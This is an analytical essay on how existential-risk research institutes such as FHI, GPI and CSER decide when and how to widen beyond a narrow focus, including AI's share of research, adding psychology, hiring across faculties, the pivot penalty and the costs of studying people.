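The shift towards AI has lasted much longer. About a quarter of the documents each year focus on it, and nearly all the other clusters discuss it to some extent. Jehn and colleagues say that early research gave AI major attention and that this has intensified over time. Measured by number of documents, other subjects have grown too. If AI accounted for a quarter of the roughly 150 documents published in 2023, more than 110 were about something else, about eleven times the field's entire output in 2010.

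Papers are a poor guide to funding and jobs, though, and the review counted neither grants nor staff. Researchers on other hazards have complained since 2025 that much of the field's funding now goes to AI and that organisations outside AI have had to cut their programmes, but these complaints do not measure how much money has moved. There are also signs that broader work is growing. Physics Today reports that CSER launched a master's degree in global risk and resilience in 2025, with about 30 students from 14 countries, and plans to admit its first doctoral students in 2027. The same article describes an undergraduate group focused on AI safety at XLab, CSER's counterpart in Chicago.

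Researchers may be sensibly concentrating on the largest risk. In 2020 Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at about one in ten. By those estimates, AI accounts for roughly three-fifths of the total risk but only a quarter of the papers, so someone who accepts the estimates could argue that AI still gets too little attention. Researchers could also point out that others had neglected AI. *What could go wrong?* reports that Boyd and Wilson searched the United Nations digital library in 2020 and found that 69% of explicit mentions of existential risks concerned nuclear war, while AI received very little attention. This second argument had weakened by 2024, when a British defence ministry report ranked AI as the greatest source of uncertainty among the forces changing the world.

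The first argument depends on estimates that Ord himself called very uncertain. Sundaram and Mani cite critics who say that the estimates are subjective and do not take enough account of the evidence. They also cite Mani and Michael Cassidy's argument that low figures can lead people to neglect a hazard. Ord put the existential risk from volcanoes at one in 10,000 this century, while Cassidy and Mani put the chance of an eruption that could threaten civilisation as high as one in six. These figures are for different events, because humanity could survive such an eruption and recover. But a funder who saw only Ord's number might decide that volcanoes needed no attention. A low estimate can also discourage people from studying a hazard, which leaves little evidence for improving the estimate.

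On the other reading, the field is neglecting subjects other than AI. How serious this is depends on how those subjects shrink. Suppose thirty researchers work on five other hazards, in groups of six, and twenty of them move to AI. If every group loses four people, each hazard is left with two, which may be too few to do useful work. If instead three groups close and the other two keep five people each, the field loses three subjects but still has two working groups. Without coordination, the first outcome is quite possible.

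Jehn and colleagues want more research on subjects other than AI, but stress that they do not want less on AI. They have some stake in this, since Jehn and one of his co-authors worked at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe, and three others worked at CSER. Adding research on other subjects is easy while the field is growing, but if the number of researchers stays the same, someone who wants more work on ecosystems has to say which other subject should lose people.

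## When and how a focused programme should widen

Few advocates of focus want an institute to stay narrow for ever. GPI's founders expected psychology and other fields to join philosophy and economics in the long run, and in their agendas they predicted the main focus only a year or two ahead. It is hard to know when to widen, because a director who widens too early gives up the benefits of concentration before they appear, and one who waits too long keeps researchers on questions that have little left to offer.

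### Signs that it is time

One warning sign is that an institute's papers respond only to each other. GPI's publications include William MacAskill's paper on whether we live at an unusually influential time in history, and a reply by Andreas Mogensen, who was also on the staff. One such exchange is fine, but a director can check whether it is typical by counting how many of the people citing the institute's papers have never worked there or visited. The number will be low in any new subject, because almost nobody else is working on it yet, so the trend over several years matters more than the level. A low count may also have a cheaper remedy than adding a discipline, since hiring a psychologist will not help if the problem is that philosophers elsewhere haven't read the papers.

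An institute has a better reason to widen when its questions depend on facts from outside its own discipline. Suppose five laboratories could each publish the genome of a dangerous virus, and publication would do more harm than good. Each laboratory has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe. If they judge independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one will publish. We can work out by simple reasoning that each laboratory should be more cautious than its own judgement suggests, but we need experiments to learn whether people behave that way. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) ran eight experiments on such decisions, some with elected policymakers. As a real example, they cited the team that synthesised the horsepox virus and published its genome, when other researchers might have chosen not to.

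If the conclusions of several of an institute's papers depend on how people would react to a warning, or on how fast an economy would recover, the programme may need somebody who can find out. But sometimes no discipline can supply the missing fact, as with the chance of extinction this century. In other cases one report is enough, and the programme doesn't need a permanent team of specialists such as demographers or astronomers. In 2021, for example, GPI issued two technical reports by Toby Newberry, one on how many lives the future might hold and one on the cost-effectiveness of looking for near-Earth objects.

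Interest from outsiders is harder to interpret. FHI treated it as a reason to hand a topic on, since another paper from the institute adds less when others are writing about the topic. But a subject that has just gained outside readers and referees may be entering its most productive years, and an institute that leaves then gives up what it spent years building. The director should find out whether the outsiders would continue without the institute. Suppose twelve people elsewhere have published on the subject's main question, but nine of them first came to it through a summer fellowship funded by the institute. The subject then has perhaps three independent researchers, probably too few to take it over.

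A new hazard is the most noticeable sign that a programme should widen, but an institute that waits for one may widen too late. FHI already had a biosafety team before COVID-19, and according to Sandberg the team noticed the outbreak early in 2020 and warned colleagues to prepare to work from home. FHI researchers then set up a forecasting project that advised officials from several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. An institute that began recruiting epidemiologists in March 2020 could not have done this. A new hazard may also seem important mainly because it is widely discussed, and many other researchers will be moving to it at the same time. Before committing a post for several years, a director should ask whether the hazard will still need more researchers once the attention has passed.

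### How the Global Priorities Institute added psychology

These signs suggest when to widen but not always which discipline to add, and GPI's choice of psychology was open to dispute.

The economist Eva Vivalt took leave from the University of Toronto to succeed Greaves as GPI's director. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, she wrote that GPI's economists had worked mostly on theory and that she wanted more empirical work. Her own research had shown her how much theory can leave unanswered. In the early 2010s she had compiled estimates of the effects of bed nets, deworming drugs and cash transfers to find out which worked best for a given outcome, but the results varied a great deal. Global development has been the subject of many studies, and she thought effects would be even harder to predict in other fields.

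Vivalt therefore planned for GPI to use more methods within economics and to cover more disciplines. She wanted a loose network of economists at other universities, who would hear about research and funding opportunities. She also wrote that GPI was trying to expand into psychology, and that its philosophers and economists were looking for useful ways to contribute to discussions of AI.

GPI had worked with psychologists before it had a psychology agenda. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2024), already published in *Cognition* in 2022, reported nine experiments with 5,776 participants. The researchers asked, among other things, whether people give happiness and suffering equal weight when they judge how good a population is. Philosophers have debated for decades how to weigh the two, but they cannot find out what most people think by arguing. Mogensen was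 the only one of the four authors at GPI. Lucius Caviola, a psychologist then at Harvard, later joined GPI's staff.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI, 2024) announced in November that philosophy, economics and psychology would each have their own research agenda. The previous version had combined philosophy and economics. The new philosophy agenda covered the long-term future, the risks and opportunities of AI, general questions of priority, and mind and well-being. The section on mind and well-being included the moral status of animals and of digital minds, meaning computer systems that might be conscious. It brought back part of the subject of animal welfare, which GPI had postponed and put in an appendix in 2019 and 2020.

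The Global Priorities Institute's *Economics Research Agenda* (2024) opened with general issues such as forecasting, evidence and cost-effectiveness, then turned to applied ones, including growth, inequality and catastrophic risk. The institute's *Psychology and Behavioral Science Research Agenda* (2024) began with morality, covering what people value and how to encourage values that lead them to improve the world effectively.

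Separate agendas make it easier for a psychologist to see where to start. They also have a drawback, because the 2020 agenda had marked some questions as belonging to both philosophy and economics. With three documents, an institute can more easily split into three small groups, each with enough people to stay busy but too few to check their own work.

An online commenter, jackva, objected to the choice of discipline. The Global Priorities Institute had justified the psychology agenda partly by saying that critical decisions about AI, pandemics and nuclear conflict depend on human psychology. Jackva replied that most such decisions happen in institutions, where politics, culture and economics explain more than individual minds do. In jackva's view, a programme to understand these decisions should recruit historians, political scientists, economists and social psychologists, and psychology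 might make up 5 to 20% of it. Caviola answered that his work came from social psychology, which takes social settings into account, and that people's beliefs and values affect how they deal with institutions. He agreed that this was only one angle.

Jackva was probably right about the stated aim, since anyone who wants to understand how a government would decide to launch nuclear weapons has to study its chain of command. Jackva also thought that effective altruists would not have been late to AI governance if they had had more people trained in policy and social science. FHI's history gives this some support, because FHI hired its first technical AI safety researcher in 2011 but set up its governance programme only in 2017. But GPI could not hire an ideal team. It already worked with a psychologist whose research fitted its questions, which was a good reason to begin with psychology, even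 if political science would have filled a larger gap.

### Nineteen papers and one psychologist

The Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI* has nineteen entries under psychology, not counting a book on effective altruism and the human mind. Eight are about catastrophic risk and the long-term future, eight about AI and digital minds, and three about moral psychology. Caviola is an author of all nineteen. The only other authors marked as GPI staff are Mogensen and Bradford Saad, who both also appear under philosophy.

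This complicates the argument that a discipline needs about three people in the same place. Caviola had no other staff psychologist among his co-authors, but he worked with researchers at New York University, Northeastern and elsewhere. Psychologists can divide an experiment between universities quite easily, with one person designing the questions and another analysing the answers, so they may depend less than philosophers do on working in the same place. The psychology programme was productive, but only three of the nineteen papers have a GPI philosopher as a co-author, so most of its output did not come from the disciplines working together.

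Some of the papers dealt with problems the field itself faces. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) found across ten studies with 5,342 participants that people are reluctant to warn about unlikely but very large risks, because they expect others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasting resources if nothing happens. If experts feel the same way, a funder who asks them about dangers will hear too little about the improbable ones.

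Philosophers debating fanaticism had asked whether people should ignore a tiny chance of making a difference. In *Misjudgment Exacerbates Collective Action Problems*, Lewis, Srna and colleagues (2024) studied the related question of whether people judge their own effect correctly, and their results suggest that people underestimate it. Arguments about how to act on small probabilities are less useful in practice if people get the probabilities wrong, so here psychology did supply something that philosophy could not.

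The programme's influence is hard to judge because GPI closed eight months after the agendas came out. Fourteen of the nineteen entries are dated 2025, and GPI's list names a journal for only two of those. Several had circulated as working papers in 2024, so GPI's psychology research began before the new agenda, but other researchers had little time to build on it while the institute was open.

### How long a new post takes to pay for itself

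An invented example shows why the length of funding matters. Suppose a director has one free post. If she uses it for current questions, it yields 1 unit of useful results in the first year and 15% less each year after that, as the easier questions run out. If she uses it for a new discipline, it yields nothing for two years, while the new person learns the subject and finds collaborators, and then 1 unit a year.

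| Years of funding | Total from current questions | Total from a new discipline |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.57 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.19 | 2 |
| 6 | 4.15 | 4 |
| 7 | 4.53 | 5 |
| 10 | 5.35 | 8 |

The director should stay with current questions if the money will last six years or less, and widen if it will last seven or more. GPI's first research posts lasted four years and FHI's contracts two or three. On these numbers, a director who looks only at the length of one contract would never widen, although an institute that stayed open for ten years would gain a lot from widening. A funder can make widening the better choice by promising the money for at least seven years.

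The turning point also depends on how long the new discipline takes to produce anything. If it takes one year, widening becomes worthwhile after five years of funding, and if it takes three, after eight. The turning point depends even more on how quickly the yield of the current questions falls. Widening becomes worthwhile after five years if the yield falls by 30% a year, but only after eleven if it falls by 5%.

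Whether to widen also depends on the programme's age. Suppose the 15% decline comes from the questions being depleted, so that it affects newcomers as much as existing staff. A four-year post on the current questions then yields 3.19 units if it starts in the programme's first year, but only 1.96 if it starts in the fourth. The same post in a new discipline yields 2 in either case. So even an institute with short contracts may have reason to widen once it has worked on the same questions for long enough.

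The example favours the new discipline by assuming that it never runs short of good questions. If its yield also falls by 15% a year once it begins, a post created there at the start of the programme never catches up with one in the original discipline, because it produces the same results two years later. The director should then wait until the yield from the old questions has fallen. With four-year posts, widening becomes worthwhile from the programme's fifth year.

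New disciplines can also fail. If the new post has an even chance of producing nothing, the director needs fourteen years of funding before widening is worthwhile on average. If she can recognise failure after two years and return the post to current questions, she needs only nine. Arranging a review after two years may be easier than finding a funder who will promise five more years of money.

The units separate the two kinds of result, but a psychologist who helps philosophers ask better questions also makes the existing posts more productive. This favours widening, provided the newcomer actually works with colleagues.

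### Hiring from another faculty

A university may make it difficult for an institute to widen. Sandberg writes that a diversity of disciplines was valuable to FHI, but that senior appointments were "nearly impossible to arrange" for people whose discipline belonged to a faculty other than philosophy. Money did not remove the obstacle. The donation behind Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant was then the largest in the Faculty of Philosophy's history, but much of the grant remained unspent. Sandberg attributes this to the faculty's limited capacity to handle hiring and to its later freeze.

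The problem is worst for senior people because they have the most to lose. A professor of public health who moves to a philosophy faculty may give up a laboratory, doctoral students and a say in appointments. But a new discipline needs senior people most, since they can judge junior researchers' work and write references that others trust.

GPI partly avoided this by bringing in senior economists on leave. Vivalt kept her post at Toronto, where she still had to teach, and Julian Jamison was on leave from Exeter. The move involves little risk for someone on leave, who still belongs to an economics department and has a job to return to. The institute bears more of the risk, because it may lose its only senior economist when the leave ends.

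FHI also recruited people at the start of their careers. In 2018 it began to fund Oxford doctoral students in subjects such as law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology, who could bring in knowledge from other departments without anyone having to create posts for them. In the same year it opened its Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years at the institute. Sandberg says that many applicants for its ordinary jobs had been too attached to narrow topics and not interested enough in connecting their work to other people's. These schemes were easier to set up than a professorship, but students in a subject such as zoology need a supervisor who knows it, so philosophers cannot supervise them.

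### Asking people to change field

A director who cannot hire from another discipline might ask existing staff to learn one. The best evidence on how this tends to go is *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a *Nature* paper on what happens when researchers move away from their previous work. It analysed 26 million papers and 1.7 million American patents, according to *Risky Business* (Musser, 2026). Just over 7% of papers by researchers with a record in a discipline were among the 5% most cited, compared with 2% of papers by newcomers. The further people moved, the worse their papers did.

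Hill and colleagues found this penalty across fields, career stages and types of funding, and among researchers who turned to COVID-19. Reputation cannot be the whole explanation, because young researchers suffer the penalty too, and they are as unknown in their old field as in the new one. Dashun Wang, a co-author of the paper, told Musser that papers by researchers who have moved far from their old field engage less with established knowledge, as one would expect from people who do not yet know the new field well.

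The evidence for the pivot penalty has limits. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) praises the data but says that the paper does not explore the benefits of changing field enough, and that the timing of rewards might explain part of the result. Citations also measure use by other academics, so they can miss practical effects. A philosopher who spends a year on food security may write a paper that few people cite but that persuades a government to store grain. The penalty applies to researchers who change field, so it is a stronger argument against retraining philosophers as psychologists than against hiring a psychologist who goes on doing psychology. The psychologist would still face some penalty if existential risk was far from her previous subject.

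Moving early has disadvantages too. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, studied 171,347 applications for doctoral places at a large American university. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to change subject from their last degree. An average change of subject went with a 5.3% lower chance of admission, after allowing for grades and other differences. This is about the same reduction as for an undergraduate average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale. Of the students who enrolled, those who had changed subject were 10.7% less likely to graduate at any given time. They published and were cited about as much as the others, and were no more likely to produce exceptional work.

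A recommendation from somebody in the new field may help. In Xiang and colleagues' main analysis, it was associated with a penalty for changing subject that was about three-quarters smaller. That difference could have been due to chance, although it was clearer with their two other measures of subject change.

Studies of whole careers suggest that switching topics does less harm later in a career. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* found that when biomedical researchers became more specialised by one standard deviation, their papers received about 25.7% more citations. The gain shrank with experience but never became a loss. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that the most productive scientists changed topic less often than others in their first twelve years, and more often after that. Productive people may have more freedom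 to move, so neither finding shows that a director can make somebody productive by telling them when to switch. But a researcher with a permanent post can survive a few uncited papers, while a postdoc on a three-year contract may not, so it is unfair to make the most junior staff responsible for widening a programme.

### What it costs to study people

An institute that adds psychology to philosophy also takes on a more expensive kind of research. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in the neighbouring field of AI safety and ethics. The team surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 of them about research with human participants, such as experiments, interviews and fieldwork. Researchers from every background valued this work more than they practised it.

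Survey respondents rated how much various obstacles had affected them, from 0 to 4. Lack of time scored highest at 2.6, followed by funding at 2.3 and participants at 1.8. One interviewee had fully planned a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI, but lost the grant for it. Another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. GPI's experiments with thousands of participants were presumably much cheaper than the abandoned study, but a philosopher's paper requires no participants, so a director who compares disciplines by salary alone will underestimate what a psychologist needs.

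Worries about careers scored only 0.9, which seems to contradict the weight GPI's founders gave them. But the survey may understate the problem, because it missed people who had avoided the field for the sake of their careers. Some interviewees had felt the pressure strongly. One doctoral student, whose supervisor cared mainly about benchmarks, planned to make a thesis look like ordinary AI research while including the social questions that seemed important.

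Technical researchers saw less advantage in studying people than researchers on the social side of AI did, and they collaborated across disciplines least often. Bo and colleagues also warn against "human-washing", adding human participants for appearance's sake without a sound study design. A small institute could make the same mistake by attaching a quick survey to a philosophy paper.

The sample was not random. Most participants came through a single conference, over 90% worked in North America or Europe, and those who agreed to interviews were probably already sympathetic to such research. Bo and colleagues recommend joint supervision, visiting researchers and grants that allow for the higher costs.

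### Routes that do not require a new post

A joint project is often the best first step, because it tests whether two disciplines can work together productively before anyone signs a long contract. The experiments on population ethics were such a test for GPI. A philosopher supplied the distinctions, psychologists supplied the method, and a psychology journal could judge the result. Nobody had to change field, and if the collaboration had failed, GPI would have lost some of Mogensen's time. However, outside partners have their own priorities and can leave when a project ends.

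Inviting visitors is an even smaller commitment for an institute. Visitors can show whether a discipline has something to offer, but a person who comes for a month will seldom take responsibility for a line of research. Visits are most useful when they lead to a project that continues after the visitor leaves.

When an institute spins out a group, as FHI did with its AI governance team, it widens the field but becomes narrower itself. One person can also widen the field by helping to start a new institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, helped to set up CSER in 2012 and became its founding executive director. Sandberg says the two institutes later benefited from each other's different approaches to similar questions. A spin-out makes sense once the group can raise its own money and no longer depends on daily contact with the rest of the institute. If the group leaves earlier, the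 result may be two weak institutes instead of one viable one.

New conferences can bring disciplines together without changing anyone's job. FHI held its second conference on AI in December 2012 alongside an existing meeting of AI researchers, and in 2013 it hosted another for philosophers and computer scientists. But many AI practitioners doubted that there was any real science in AI safety, so FHI's researchers also began to publish at established AI conferences, where they had to satisfy referees from that field.

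Sharing a venue is not enough to make people work together. Bo and colleagues recruited most of their interviewees at a conference that brings AI safety and AI ethics researchers together. Several interviewees appreciated the conference, but one thought its attempts to connect the two groups "didn't quite work this year". A new journal for the whole field, if it could find enough authors, would face the same difficulty. Researchers who publish in the journals of the discipline whose methods they use have to explain existential risk to referees who have never studied it, but those referees can tell whether the experiment was sound.
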